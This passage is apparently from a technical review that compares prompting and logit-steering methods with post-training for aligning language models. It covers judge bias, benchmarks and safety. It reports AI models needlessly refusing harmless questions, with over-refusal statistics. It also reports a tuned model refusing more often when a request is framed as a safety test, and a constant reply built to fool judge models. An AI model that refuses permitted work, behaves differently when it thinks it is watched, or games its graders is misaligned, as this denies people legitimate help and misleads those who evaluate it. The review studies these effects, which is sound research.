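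The prompted Llama 2 beat the chat model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge and came within about a point of it on GSM8K, so its deficits elsewhere were evidently not due to missing knowledge. Three of its five largest deficits were on yes-or-no questions, where it scored below both the plain base model and the 50 percent expected from guessing. Gemma 2 with the same prompt scored 9.2 percent on Coin Flip, which is also a yes-or-no task.

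URIAL's examples may be the cause. They are a refusal and two overviews in numbered points, and none ends with a verdict. A model that copies this style might discuss a yes-or-no question at length without choosing an answer. A judge of quality could find such a response thorough, but it would count as wrong on a test with one right answer. This is a guess, because Fei and colleagues explain the failures only for OLMo.

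### Grading without an answer key

GPT-4o also graded eight of the eleven correctness benchmarks, so the contrast isn't simply between a judge model and a strict program. On those eight, it compared the tested model's final answer with the known solution and ignored the reasoning. On just-eval-instruct, it had to notice errors without a known solution.

Quality scores also give partial credit to wrong answers. Lin and colleagues report that when the tuned Mistral 7B wrongly said Facebook hadn't changed its corporate name, GPT-4 gave the answer 1 out of 5 each for helpfulness and factuality, 2 for depth, 3 for engagement and 5 for clarity. Those scores average 2.4, while a test of correctness would give the answer zero.

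The questions differ too. Much of just-eval-instruct consists of requests for advice, explanations or creative writing, which can have many acceptable answers. Fei and colleagues didn't grade the same answers in both ways, so their results don't separate the effect of the judge from that of the questions.

### Little room at the top of the scale

Quality scores for good models also bunch together near the maximum. These are some of Lin and colleagues' original results on just-eval-instruct:

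| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.81 | 4.98 | 4.83 | 4.33 | 4.58 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.49 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.80 |

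On just-eval-instruct, the prompted Llama 2 70B leads its chat version by 0.07 points, which is more than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. It is much more likely that the scores barely reflect differences in ability at this level than that the prompt was a bigger improvement than a new generation of OpenAI's models. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 led Llama 2 70B with URIAL by only 0.05 points on just-eval-instruct, about a hundredth of the scale's range, but by 1.88 points on MT-Bench, about a fifth of that scale's range.

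Averaging the asp的 scores also hides differences. Llama 2 70B with URIAL beats GPT-4 by 0.24 points on engagement and trails it by 0.25 on factuality, so the two differences almost cancel out. Even the prompted 7-billion-parameter model scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on engagement, though it scores 0.74 points lower on factuality. The prompted 70-billion-parameter model leads its own chat version on factuality too, so its advantage over that version doesn't come only from tone.

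Win rates have the opposite problem, because an answer slightly worse than the reference model's still loses the comparison. A small but consistent difference in quality can therefore produce a large difference in win rate. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 6.95 on the first turn of MT-Bench, 84 percent of the tuned version's 8.27. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate of 7.3 percent was only 30 percent of the tuned version's. Neither the 84 percent nor the 30 percent measures how much of the tuned model's ability the prompt recovered.

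### The preference for long answers

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the researchers measured this by asking models either to be concise or to "answer with as much detail as possible". The judge compared each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's usual answer to the same instruction, which gave these win rates:

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
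|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt was enough to move GPT-4 Turbo from losing most comparisons with itself to winning most of them. This matters for prompting methods because a prompt can easily include a similar instruction. URIAL's system message, for example, asks for detailed information.

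The corrected win rates come from a statistical adjustment that works in two steps:

1. A regression predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the reference answer's, and how difficult the instruction is.
2. The program sets the length term to zero, recalculates the chance of winning for each instruction and averages the results.

The formula for the first step is:

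P(win) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d / s) + difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d across instructions, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an already long answer gains little from extra length. If the model term is −0.5, φ is 1, the difficulty term is 0 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the predicted chance of winning is 56.5 percent. Without the length term, it is 37.8 percent.

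The correction for length brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF were among those that lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the preference for length.

The corrected scores still depend somewhat on length. Claude 2.1's ranged from 18.2 to 30.3 percent. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate can be wrong if a model doesn't produce both long and short answers, because the regression then lacks the data to estimate how length affects that model's results. This could be a problem for a base model that copies the length of the examples in its prompt.

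Length bias can't explain URIAL's lead over Llama 2 70B Chat, because Llama's answers were longer. Style and the bunching of scores are more serious concerns for that result.

### Style without substance

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023) showed how a familiar style can mislead people seven months before URIAL. The team tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Their largest training set had about 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

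About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people might look up on Wikipedia. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

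| Model | Base | Tuned on general ChatGPT conversations | Tuned on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Training on general conversations made the models less accurate, although people liked their answers much better. Training on 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test raised accuracy, but only for that kind of task.

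The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the 13-billion-parameter base model also used one 13 percent of the time and the fully trained imitation model 81 percent, close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain a reinforcement learning method with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct while the imitation model's is completely wrong.

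Crowd workers without expert knowledge can easily miss such errors, especially if they have little time. Gudibande and colleagues removed programming questions from the comparison because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably. That left out a subject where the imitation models were weak.

URIAL imitates ChatGPT's style on purpose, but the base model it prompts has the same pretraining as the chat model it is compared with, whereas the imitation models had much less knowledge than ChatGPT. The prompted model is therefore unlikely to have much less knowledge than the chat model, which fits Llama 2's good result on MMLU. Still, if raters reward a familiar style, they can also overlook other deficits, such as careless reasoning or a missing conclusion.

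Judges do need some content, however, unless a reply is designed to deceive them. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question, written to confuse the judge about which text it was grading. The program obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench. Ordinary constant replies that merely praised their own quality won less than 1 percent of comparisons. The result shows that deliberate cheating can work, but it doesn't mean that a polite tone alone can win.

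### How far judges agree with each other

Newer judge models also disagree a good deal. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) asked three large tuned models to choose between a base model's answer and another model's correction of it, picking the one free of harmful content. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Three reward models reached 0.43, based on which answer each scored higher.

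These numbers make the judges look less reliable than they were. In most comparisons, the corrected answer won more than 90 percent of the time, and alpha penalizes disagreement heavily when results are so one-sided. If two judges each choose the corrected answer 97 percent of the time, they will agree on about 94 percent of cases by chance, so a few disagreements can bring alpha close to zero.

The closer contests are a better test of reliability. One correction model won only about 30 to 65 percent of its comparisons, depending on the questions, and the average alpha for these was between 0.25 and 0.44. When verdicts are evenly split, an alpha of 0.4 means two judges agree on about 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance.

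With this much disagreement, a narrow lead under one judge may not hold under another. URIAL scored higher than tuning in 2023 but slightly lower when another team used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. Azmat and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, which makes the result depend less on any one judge but doesn't correct a bias that all three share.

### The case for judging quality

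Judge models have stayed in use partly because their judgments often match people's. GPT-based verdicts matched most human choices in Lin and colleagues' comparisons, and length-controlled AlpacaEval ranks models almost exactly as Chatbot Arena users do. This is good evidence that people will like the answers a judge prefers, but weaker evidence that those answers are correct, since crowd workers and GPT-4 were misled in the same way in the imitation study. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that people on the internet may pay more attention to surface features than to facts.

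To address this problem, Lin and colleagues scored each aspect separately and had the judge explain every score. The separate scores show that URIAL scores lower than GPT-4 on factuality, which the average hides. But the judge's general impression of an answer can affect all of its scores. In the murder mystery example, GPT-4 wrote that neither answer contained factual information, yet it gave the chat model's refusal a 3 for factuality and the prompted model's list of ideas a 5.

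Style is also worth measuring because users have to read and understand an answer before it can help them. A base model that rambles or repeats the question is a poor assistant even if it has learned the answer. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models followed instructions much better than the base models did and produced less toxic text.

Tests with known answers can also give misleading scores. In the puzzle about the last letters of words, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored only 2.7 percent because it wrote the letters as capitals. Its score rose to 94 percent when Fei and colleagues ignored capitalization. Format can thus distort both kinds of score, since a strict program can reject a capable model's answers over a trivial difference and a judge can accept a wrong answer because it is well formatted. It makes sense to use both and report them separately.

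### What a fair comparison would include

Some instructions have requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. In one example from Fei and colleagues, the user asks for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. The tuned Gemma 2 27B came close with "You're yearningly youthful, yet yearningly wise." Nudging with Gemma 2 produced "You are a helpful assistant," which is fluent, but only its first word meets the requirement. The small guide model had also failed the task on its own, so it was a poor source of help. Checking hundreds of such requests would show how often each method does what the user asked, regardless of how a judge rates the tone.

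Azmat and colleagues' experiments include a related comparison of prompted and tuned models. The task was to decide whether another model's answer was harmful, and people had already labelled the answers. The base models saw four solved examples, while the tuned models got only an instruction. The score is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher harm rating than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level. These are the results on a test set called BeaverTails:

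| Model | Base with four examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.617 | 0.811 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.719 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.463 | 0.809 |

The tuned models also did better on two of the other three test sets. On the third, which concerned refusals, the prompted base models did as well or better. The comparison also depends on the choice of score. On BeaverTails, the tuned Mistral ranked the answers much better than the prompted one but called too few of them harmful. When the models had to answer yes or no, the tuned one was right 55 percent of the time and the prompted one 57 percent.

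A fair comparison also needs multi-turn conversations, because prompted models decline more than tuned ones after the first answer. Adding two-turn examples to the prompt narrows that gap, so the prompt being tested should include some.

URIAL takes up less than 1 percent of Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context window, so space is now less of a concern than whether a base model can carry out a request about a long document. Base models may struggle with this, since the prompted Llama 3 70B did much worse than the tuned version on MT-Bench's extraction questions, which ask for information from a short text. Fei and colleagues leave open how well nudging would work with long texts or requests that have several parts.

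For tool use, the prompt should contain sample calls. The base models that failed on *ContractBench* weren't given any. A program can check whether each call has the right form and whether the task succeeds, so style can't affect the score much.

Evaluations should also test each method at more than one decoding setting. Using Mistral 7B v0.2, Zhao and colleagues compared the base model, the base model with URIAL and the tuned model at different temperatures and top-p values. The tuned model performed about equally well throughout. URIAL was nearly as stable, but its answers got worse at a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens. The base model without URIAL was the most sensitive to the settings. A developer who wants varied answers, for creative writing, for instance, would therefore have less freedom to adjust these settings with URIAL than with the tuned model.

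The last requirement is computing time per answer. URIAL's prompt adds some computation, but its answers with Llama 2 70B were a third shorter than the chat model's, which saves time. Azmat and colleagues timed tuned models and correction models but not prompted base models.

Nudging made each answer from Llama 2 70B take about 15 percent longer than with the base model alone. Tuning takes more computation at the start but adds none to each answer. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest Tülu 3 model took 11,776 processor-hours. If nudging also slowed that model by 15 percent, the extra time would add up to this amount after about 79,000 processor-hours of answering questions, which the 256 processors used for the training run would complete in less than two weeks. The estimate leaves out the earlier stages of tuning, which would lengthen the period, but for a busy service, tuning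 would still make up for its initial computation fairly quickly. For a research group that only needs answers to a few thousand test questions, it might never do so.

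## Safety behaviour without tuning

A fair comparison of tuning-free methods with tuning also has to cover requests that an assistant should refuse. An assistant can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Most tests of tuning-free methods count only the first kind of failure, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### Harmful requests and the URIAL prompt

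The safety scores in just-eval-instruct rest on 200 harmful requests and a single judge, ChatGPT. These are the averages that Lin and colleagues report, from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe):

| Prompt or model | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| Plain examples | 1.97 | – | – |
| Retrieved examples | 2.17 | – | – |
| URIAL, one example | – | – | 4.88 |
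| URIAL, three examples | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |
| Official tuned model | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

With Llama 2 7B, retrieved examples closed 17 percent of the safety gap between the base model and the chat model, while URIAL's three examples closed 79 percent and its eight examples 99 percent. Ordinary examples mostly show an assistant doing what the user asks, which probably makes the base model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

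URIAL's prompt contains a worked refusal, and the eight-example version adds another safety example. But copying these examples can't fully explain the safe responses, because Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 on safety with a single example about renewable energy. That prompt's only instruction to avoid harmful content was in its system message. Lin and colleagues didn't try the one-example prompt on a smaller model.

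An average can also hide serious failures. If all the other answers were perfect, 200 answers with an average score of 4.29 could include 35 highly unsafe ones, compared with only one at an average of 4.97. The difference between three and eight examples could therefore matter much more to a developer than one would expect from a gap of 0.68 points.

### Toxic text and guided answers

Proxy-tuning cut toxic output on ToxiGen to zero for Llama 2 70B and from 70.4 to 0.1 percent for the 13B model. The test prompts a model with a list of hateful statements, and a base model tends to add another because that is the most plausible continuation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the 13B base model adds an insult to a list about disabled people, while the proxy-tuned version replies that it can't agree with such beliefs and that everyone deserves dignity.

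The result shows that the borrowed change in logits is strong enough to break a pattern the large base model usually follows. The test didn't cover direct requests for harmful help, or whether the combination refuses harmless questions about the same groups. The small chat model also scored zero on its own, so the large base model can't have made it any safer on this test.

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on the harmful requests in just-eval-instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. They report that a small tuned guide made the base models much safer, and about as safe as the large tuned models, but they show the safety scores only in a chart. For this benchmark they also raised the confidence threshold below which the guide is used, from 0.3 to 0.4 for Gemma 2 and to 0.5 for OLMo, so the guide had more influence than in the tests of correctness.

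One weakness of nudging is that the guide does nothing where the base model is confident, so it would not stop a base model that confidently began to comply with a harmful request. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that this may not happen often. Their method also steers only at uncertain positions, and it intervened more often on harmful requests than on ordinary ones because harmful requests left the base models less certain.

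That method, SIA, improved answers to harmful requests more than answers to ordinary ones. With every token steered, the average reward of Qwen3 1.7B rose by 22.7 points on a sample of harmful requests but by only 3.7 on AlpacaEval. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gains were 17.4 and 9.4 points. Safety was also where the Llama 3 base models caught up with their instruct versions. However, the value model that steered them was trained partly on a dataset built for safety moderation, so the result supports low-compute training more than it supports doing without training.

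### Refusing harmless requests

Llama 2 70B Chat received a perfect 5.00 for safety, but it also refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The safety score couldn't reflect that mistake because all 200 requests used to calculate it were harmful.

Prompting can cause the same problem on a larger scale. With URIAL in its prompt, OLMo 7B refused ordinary questions and scored 0 percent on Coin Flip, 5.4 percent on StrategyQA and 1.3 percent on Sports Understanding, which are all sets of yes-or-no questions. Without the prompt, the same base model scored 22.4, 40.6 and 38.5 percent. A developer who tested the prompted model only on harmful requests could have concluded that it was very safe.

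XSTest measures needless refusal with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Gan and colleagues used it to compare nudging with BlendIn, their method of averaging the guide's and the base model's predictions. These are the scores in percent:

| Guide and base model | Nudging | BlendIn | Share of tokens from the guide (nudging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama guiding Gemma | 90 | 90 | 22.9% |
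| Qwen guiding Gemma | 47 | 48 | 35.4% |
| Qwen guiding Llama | 52 | 54 | 35.3% |

The choice of guide mattered far more than the choice between nudging and BlendIn, whose scores differed by amounts well within the margin of error. On XSTest, as on some other benchmarks, heavier use of the guide was associated with significantly worse scores.

The absolute numbers are doubtful, though. On a sample of 100 prompts, the Llama–Gemma pair scored 10 percent with nudging and 15 percent with BlendIn, and sampling error can't explain a drop from 90 percent to either score. The paper also reports only accuracy, so a low score might reflect needless refusals or poor answers.

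A clearer picture of the trade-off comes from models that had already been through post-training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added a short reminder to the system prompt of three Qwen3 models, telling them not to answer questions that violate regulations. The table gives averages over five sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones:

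| Model | Safe answers, no reminder | Safe answers, reminder | Needless refusals, no reminder | Needless refusals, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.7% | 77.9% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.8% | 88.7% | 5.9% | 14.4% |

The reminder made the models safer but more than doubled the rate of needless refusals. Most of the increase came from OR-Bench-Hard, where the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals rose from 15.1 to 40.9 percent. On XSTest they rose only from 3.2 to 4.8 percent, so testing on XSTest alone would have shown almost no side effects.

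Training did better on both measures. Wang and colleagues taught the models to look up safety rules when needed, then used reinforcement learning to reward safe answers to harmful questions and useful answers to sensitive but harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 99.0 percent safe answers with 4.3 percent needless refusals. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because models from the same Qwen3-Guard series supplied part of the reward and judged the final answers. Some kinds of training still trade safety against needless refusals. When the same 8-billion-parameter model was instead fine-tuned on an existing set of safety examples, it gave 91.2 percent safe answers but refused 18.9 percent of the harmless requests.

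### Why the first words matter so much

Whether a model refuses depends largely on how its answer begins. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful requests, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The tuned version of Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent of cases. The researchers then wrote openings of this kind for the base models and let them continue. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

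| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model can do this because it learns from ordinary text in pretraining that people who write "I cannot" seldom use the next sentence to do what they have just refused to do.

Safety tuning seems to take advantage of the same pattern. Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each token of ready-made harmful answers and found that they differed mainly over the first few tokens. They attribute this to how models are trained. Fine-tuning examples rarely start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly every answer with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful text for the reward model to penalise, so training does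 little to correct later tokens.

This helps to explain why refusal is one of the easier parts of a tuned model to imitate. A prompt or guide only has to change the opening, and the base model can continue from there. In URIAL's prompt, all three example answers begin with "Hi!" or "Hello!", so the next few words determine whether the model refuses. The refusal continues with "I'm sorry to hear that", while the answer about renewable energy continues with "Absolutely". If the prompt makes the apology too likely for a particular base model, the model will also refuse harmless questions. This may have happened to OLMo, although Fei and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

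If tuning mostly affects the opening of a response, a tuned model that has begun to comply with a harmful request has little to make it stop. A prompted base model that scores 4.97 against a chat model's 5.00 may therefore be close partly because the chat model's safety training is shallow. However, Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that later tokens also matter. On harmful requests, steering only the first tokens worked about as well as other rules for choosing which tokens to steer when they steered few tokens, but it soon stopped improving as they steered more.

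Newer training methods affect the model's behaviour further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, averaged over three models.

Tuned models may also detect harm later in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a clear signal of harmfulness in a tuned model's activations when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through an answer. The signal becomes clearer as the harmful text gets longer, but it is much weaker at the answer's ordinary words. Base models have had little or no training with such markers, so a prompted base model may not produce an equivalent signal.

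Prompts and borrowed logits steer a model without changing its weights, so their effect lasts only while they are applied. Both can steer the model towards harmful behaviour as well as away from it.

### Tuning also changes when a model refuses

Post-training can also change which circumstances make a model cautious. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the base and instruct versions of OLMo 3 7B on 20 requests, ranging from clearly harmful to harmless. They introduced each request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. With two wordings and seven answers per wording, each model gave 280 answers under each framing. A judge model that couldn't see the framing sorted the answers. The table gives the percentages that it classed as refusals or as harmful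 help:

| Framing | Base, refused | Instruct, refused | Base, harmful help | Instruct, harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25.7 | 59.3 | 26.1 | 3.6 |
| Live user | 36.4 | 55.0 | 20.4 | 7.1 |
| Standalone request | 25.7 | 47.5 | 19.6 | 6.4 |

Most of the remaining answers carried on writing the prompt instead of responding to it.

The base model refused most often when the request seemed to come from a live user, while the tuned model did so when it seemed to be part of a safety evaluation. Tuning raised the refusal rate under every framing, but more for evaluations (33.6 percentage points) than for live users (18.6). A safety test presented as a test would therefore overstate how much tuning changed this model's behaviour with real users.

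The evidence for the reversal is thin. The tuned model refused 4.3 points more often in evaluations than with live users, a gap that could easily be chance. A test of whether tuning changed the effect of the evaluation framing on refusals only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The judge also counted blank answers as refusals, and about half of the tuned model's answers to harm-related requests were blank. Of the tuned model's 48 harmful answers, 29 came from a single request. Under a second judge, the tuned model still gave the fewest unsafe answers in the evaluation framing.

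The reversal isn't a general effect of tuning either. Four tuned models from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families refused more often with a live user, as OLMo's base model did, although the second judge found much smaller differences between families. Burnat and Davidson suspect that OLMo's training data caused the reversal, but they didn't examine the data.

The base model also received no example answers, so the experiment doesn't test in-context alignment, but it does show what a prompt would have to reproduce. A few example refusals can show a base model how to decline, but they may not change when it tends to decline. A useful next test would be to run URIAL under all three framings.

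### Honesty and long tasks

None of these studies compared prompting or borrowed logits with tuning on whether the model honestly admits uncertainty or reports its own actions. The nearest evidence is that proxy-tuning gave more true answers than the chat model on TruthfulQA. But that benchmark tests for common misconceptions, and a model could avoid all of them and still falsely tell a user that it had booked a flight.

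Nobody has compared consistency over long tasks either. The safety tests above all score single answers, but an assistant working through a task with many steps has to keep to its limits throughout. URIAL's answers become noticeably worse on the second turn of MT-Bench, so a refusal in the first turn is weak evidence that the model will refuse in the tenth. Fei and colleagues also leave open whether nudging introduces bias against particular groups, and they tested it only in English.

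## Later tests of how much post-training adds

Many researchers took the success of prompts and borrowed logits as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the LIMA study's claim that tuning mostly teaches a model which format to answer in. From 2024 on, several groups tested this hypothesis directly. The hypothesis does not imply that developers can skip tuning, because tuning might add very little and still be hard to replace with a prompt.

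### Gains that continue with more data

The early evidence came mostly from chat, where a judge compares answers to open questions. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested skills that can be scored more objectively: school mathematics, programming, multi-step factual questions, and instruction-following that a program can check. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 100 to 10,000 examples of one skill at a time.

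Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. Each additional example therefore helps less than the one before, but accuracy keeps improving beyond a thousand examples.

GPT-4o then sorted the tuned Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. The models' formatting improved little after 100 training examples, but their errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew.

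The researchers also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and compared it with versions tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o chose between their answers using LIMA's judging prompt:

| Task | Correct, LIMA examples | Correct, task examples | Judge prefers LIMA version | Judge prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
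| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On the maths questions, the judge almost always preferred the model that was right a third as often as the other. This didn't happen on the multi-step questions, so the judge's preference for a chatty style depends on the task.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for every skill, but weaker evidence that tuning creates the skill. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B base model did better on GSM8K with five worked examples in its prompt than Llama 3 8B did after tuning on 1,000 maths solutions. The testing programs differ, but much of the improvement in the tuning experiment may have come from bringing out an ability the base model already had.

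### Learning about new events

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning can help a model use facts it had not been trained on. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends. To answer one question, about the father of 2023's most-streamed artist on Spotify, the model has to identify the artist as Miley Cyrus and then name Billy Ray Cyrus.

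They compared the base model with a version tuned to reason in steps, using only older facts. The scores are percentages of correct answers to these two-step questions:

| Source of the new facts | Base model | Reasoning-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 27 |
| Further tuning on the events | 37 | 55 |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 34 | 71 |

Further tuning on the events raised the two models' scores by similar amounts, 25 and 28 points. The reasoning-tuned model stayed ahead mainly because it started with a higher score. But putting the event in the prompt raised its score by 44 points and the base model's by only 22. Some of that advantage came from learning to answer questions at all, since a model tuned on LIMA's general examples scored 48 percent with the event in its prompt. Practice in reasoning seems to account for most of the remaining 23 points. The experiments covered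 supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

### Drawing out ability, or adding it

Lambert (2025) calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in September 2026. Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But those gains don't always extend to harder skills, and Lambert thinks this is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

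Lambert, in his own elicitation theory, also attributes most of a model's potential to pretraining. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start each season with a new chassis and spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more from those improvements than from changing the chassis. The Allen Institute for AI similarly raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with a second version that had new post-training and mostly unchanged pretraining.

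Although the two views agree about where ability comes from, they disagree about how much work it takes to make it usable. Lambert expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on other reasoning tests too. Companies are also using more computation for this stage. DeepSeek used 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of the computation for the whole model. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours.

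Computing time is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, though. If the reward only records whether an answer is right, it supplies at most one bit of information per answer, even if the model writes thousands of tokens to reach it. A long training run may therefore add little information. This is consistent with the finding that a pair of small models could transfer part of the change in reasoning to a larger one.

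### Reproducing a tuned model's answers

If tuning only selects from what a base model can already write, a suitable prompt should get the base model to write the tuned model's answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. The test used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA.

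They measured how similar two answers were by reducing each to its set of word stems, without common words such as "the":

similarity = stems in both answers / stems in either answer

If two answers each contain 60 distinct word stems and share 30, their similarity is 30/90, or 0.33. Two answers from Llama 2 Chat to the same question were about this similar on average. A base model whose answers were this similar to the chat model's would be as close to the chat model as the chat model's answers are to each other.

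The base model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers recorded the similarity of the closest one to an answer from the chat model. The table also gives the average over all five:

| Llama 2 base model's prompt | Controversial, closest | Controversial, average | Open-ended, closest | Open-ended, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
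| URIAL's questions with the chat model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| The same, with a hint for each question | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Chat model compared with itself | – | 0.36 | – | 0.34 |

The published claim of a match is based on comparing the closest of five base-model answers with the chat model's average similarity to itself. By that measure, the base model with hints comes very close on the open-ended questions (0.33 against 0.34). The gap is larger when averages are used for both models, at 0.28 against 0.34 on the open-ended questions and 0.25 against 0.36 on the controversial ones. Mistral did better. With hints, its average on the open-ended questions was 0.31, slightly higher than the tuned model's similarity to itself (0.29).

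The hints supply the content of the answer, so the base model only has to write it out. Each hint is a two- or three-sentence summary of the chat model's earlier answer to the same question. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, under instructions to include every important detail someone would need to write a similar answer, but no direct quotations. In the example about renewable energy, the chat model lists ten sources and the summary names all ten in the same order.

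Even without the hints, three examples of the chat model's answers to other questions accounted for about 70 to 75 percent of the increase in similarity from the question alone to the prompt with hints. Examples therefore bring out much of the chat model's manner and some of its usual content. The base model can also write a particular answer when hints give it an outline, but this doesn't show that it would have chosen that outline itself.

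With hints, Llama 2's answers to the open-ended questions were worded similarly to the chat model's but still scored lower, with 4.60 against 4.94 for helpfulness and 4.10 against 4.72 for depth. Lake and colleagues left out coding and tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the skills Lambert has in mind.

### Measuring tuning by the length of a program

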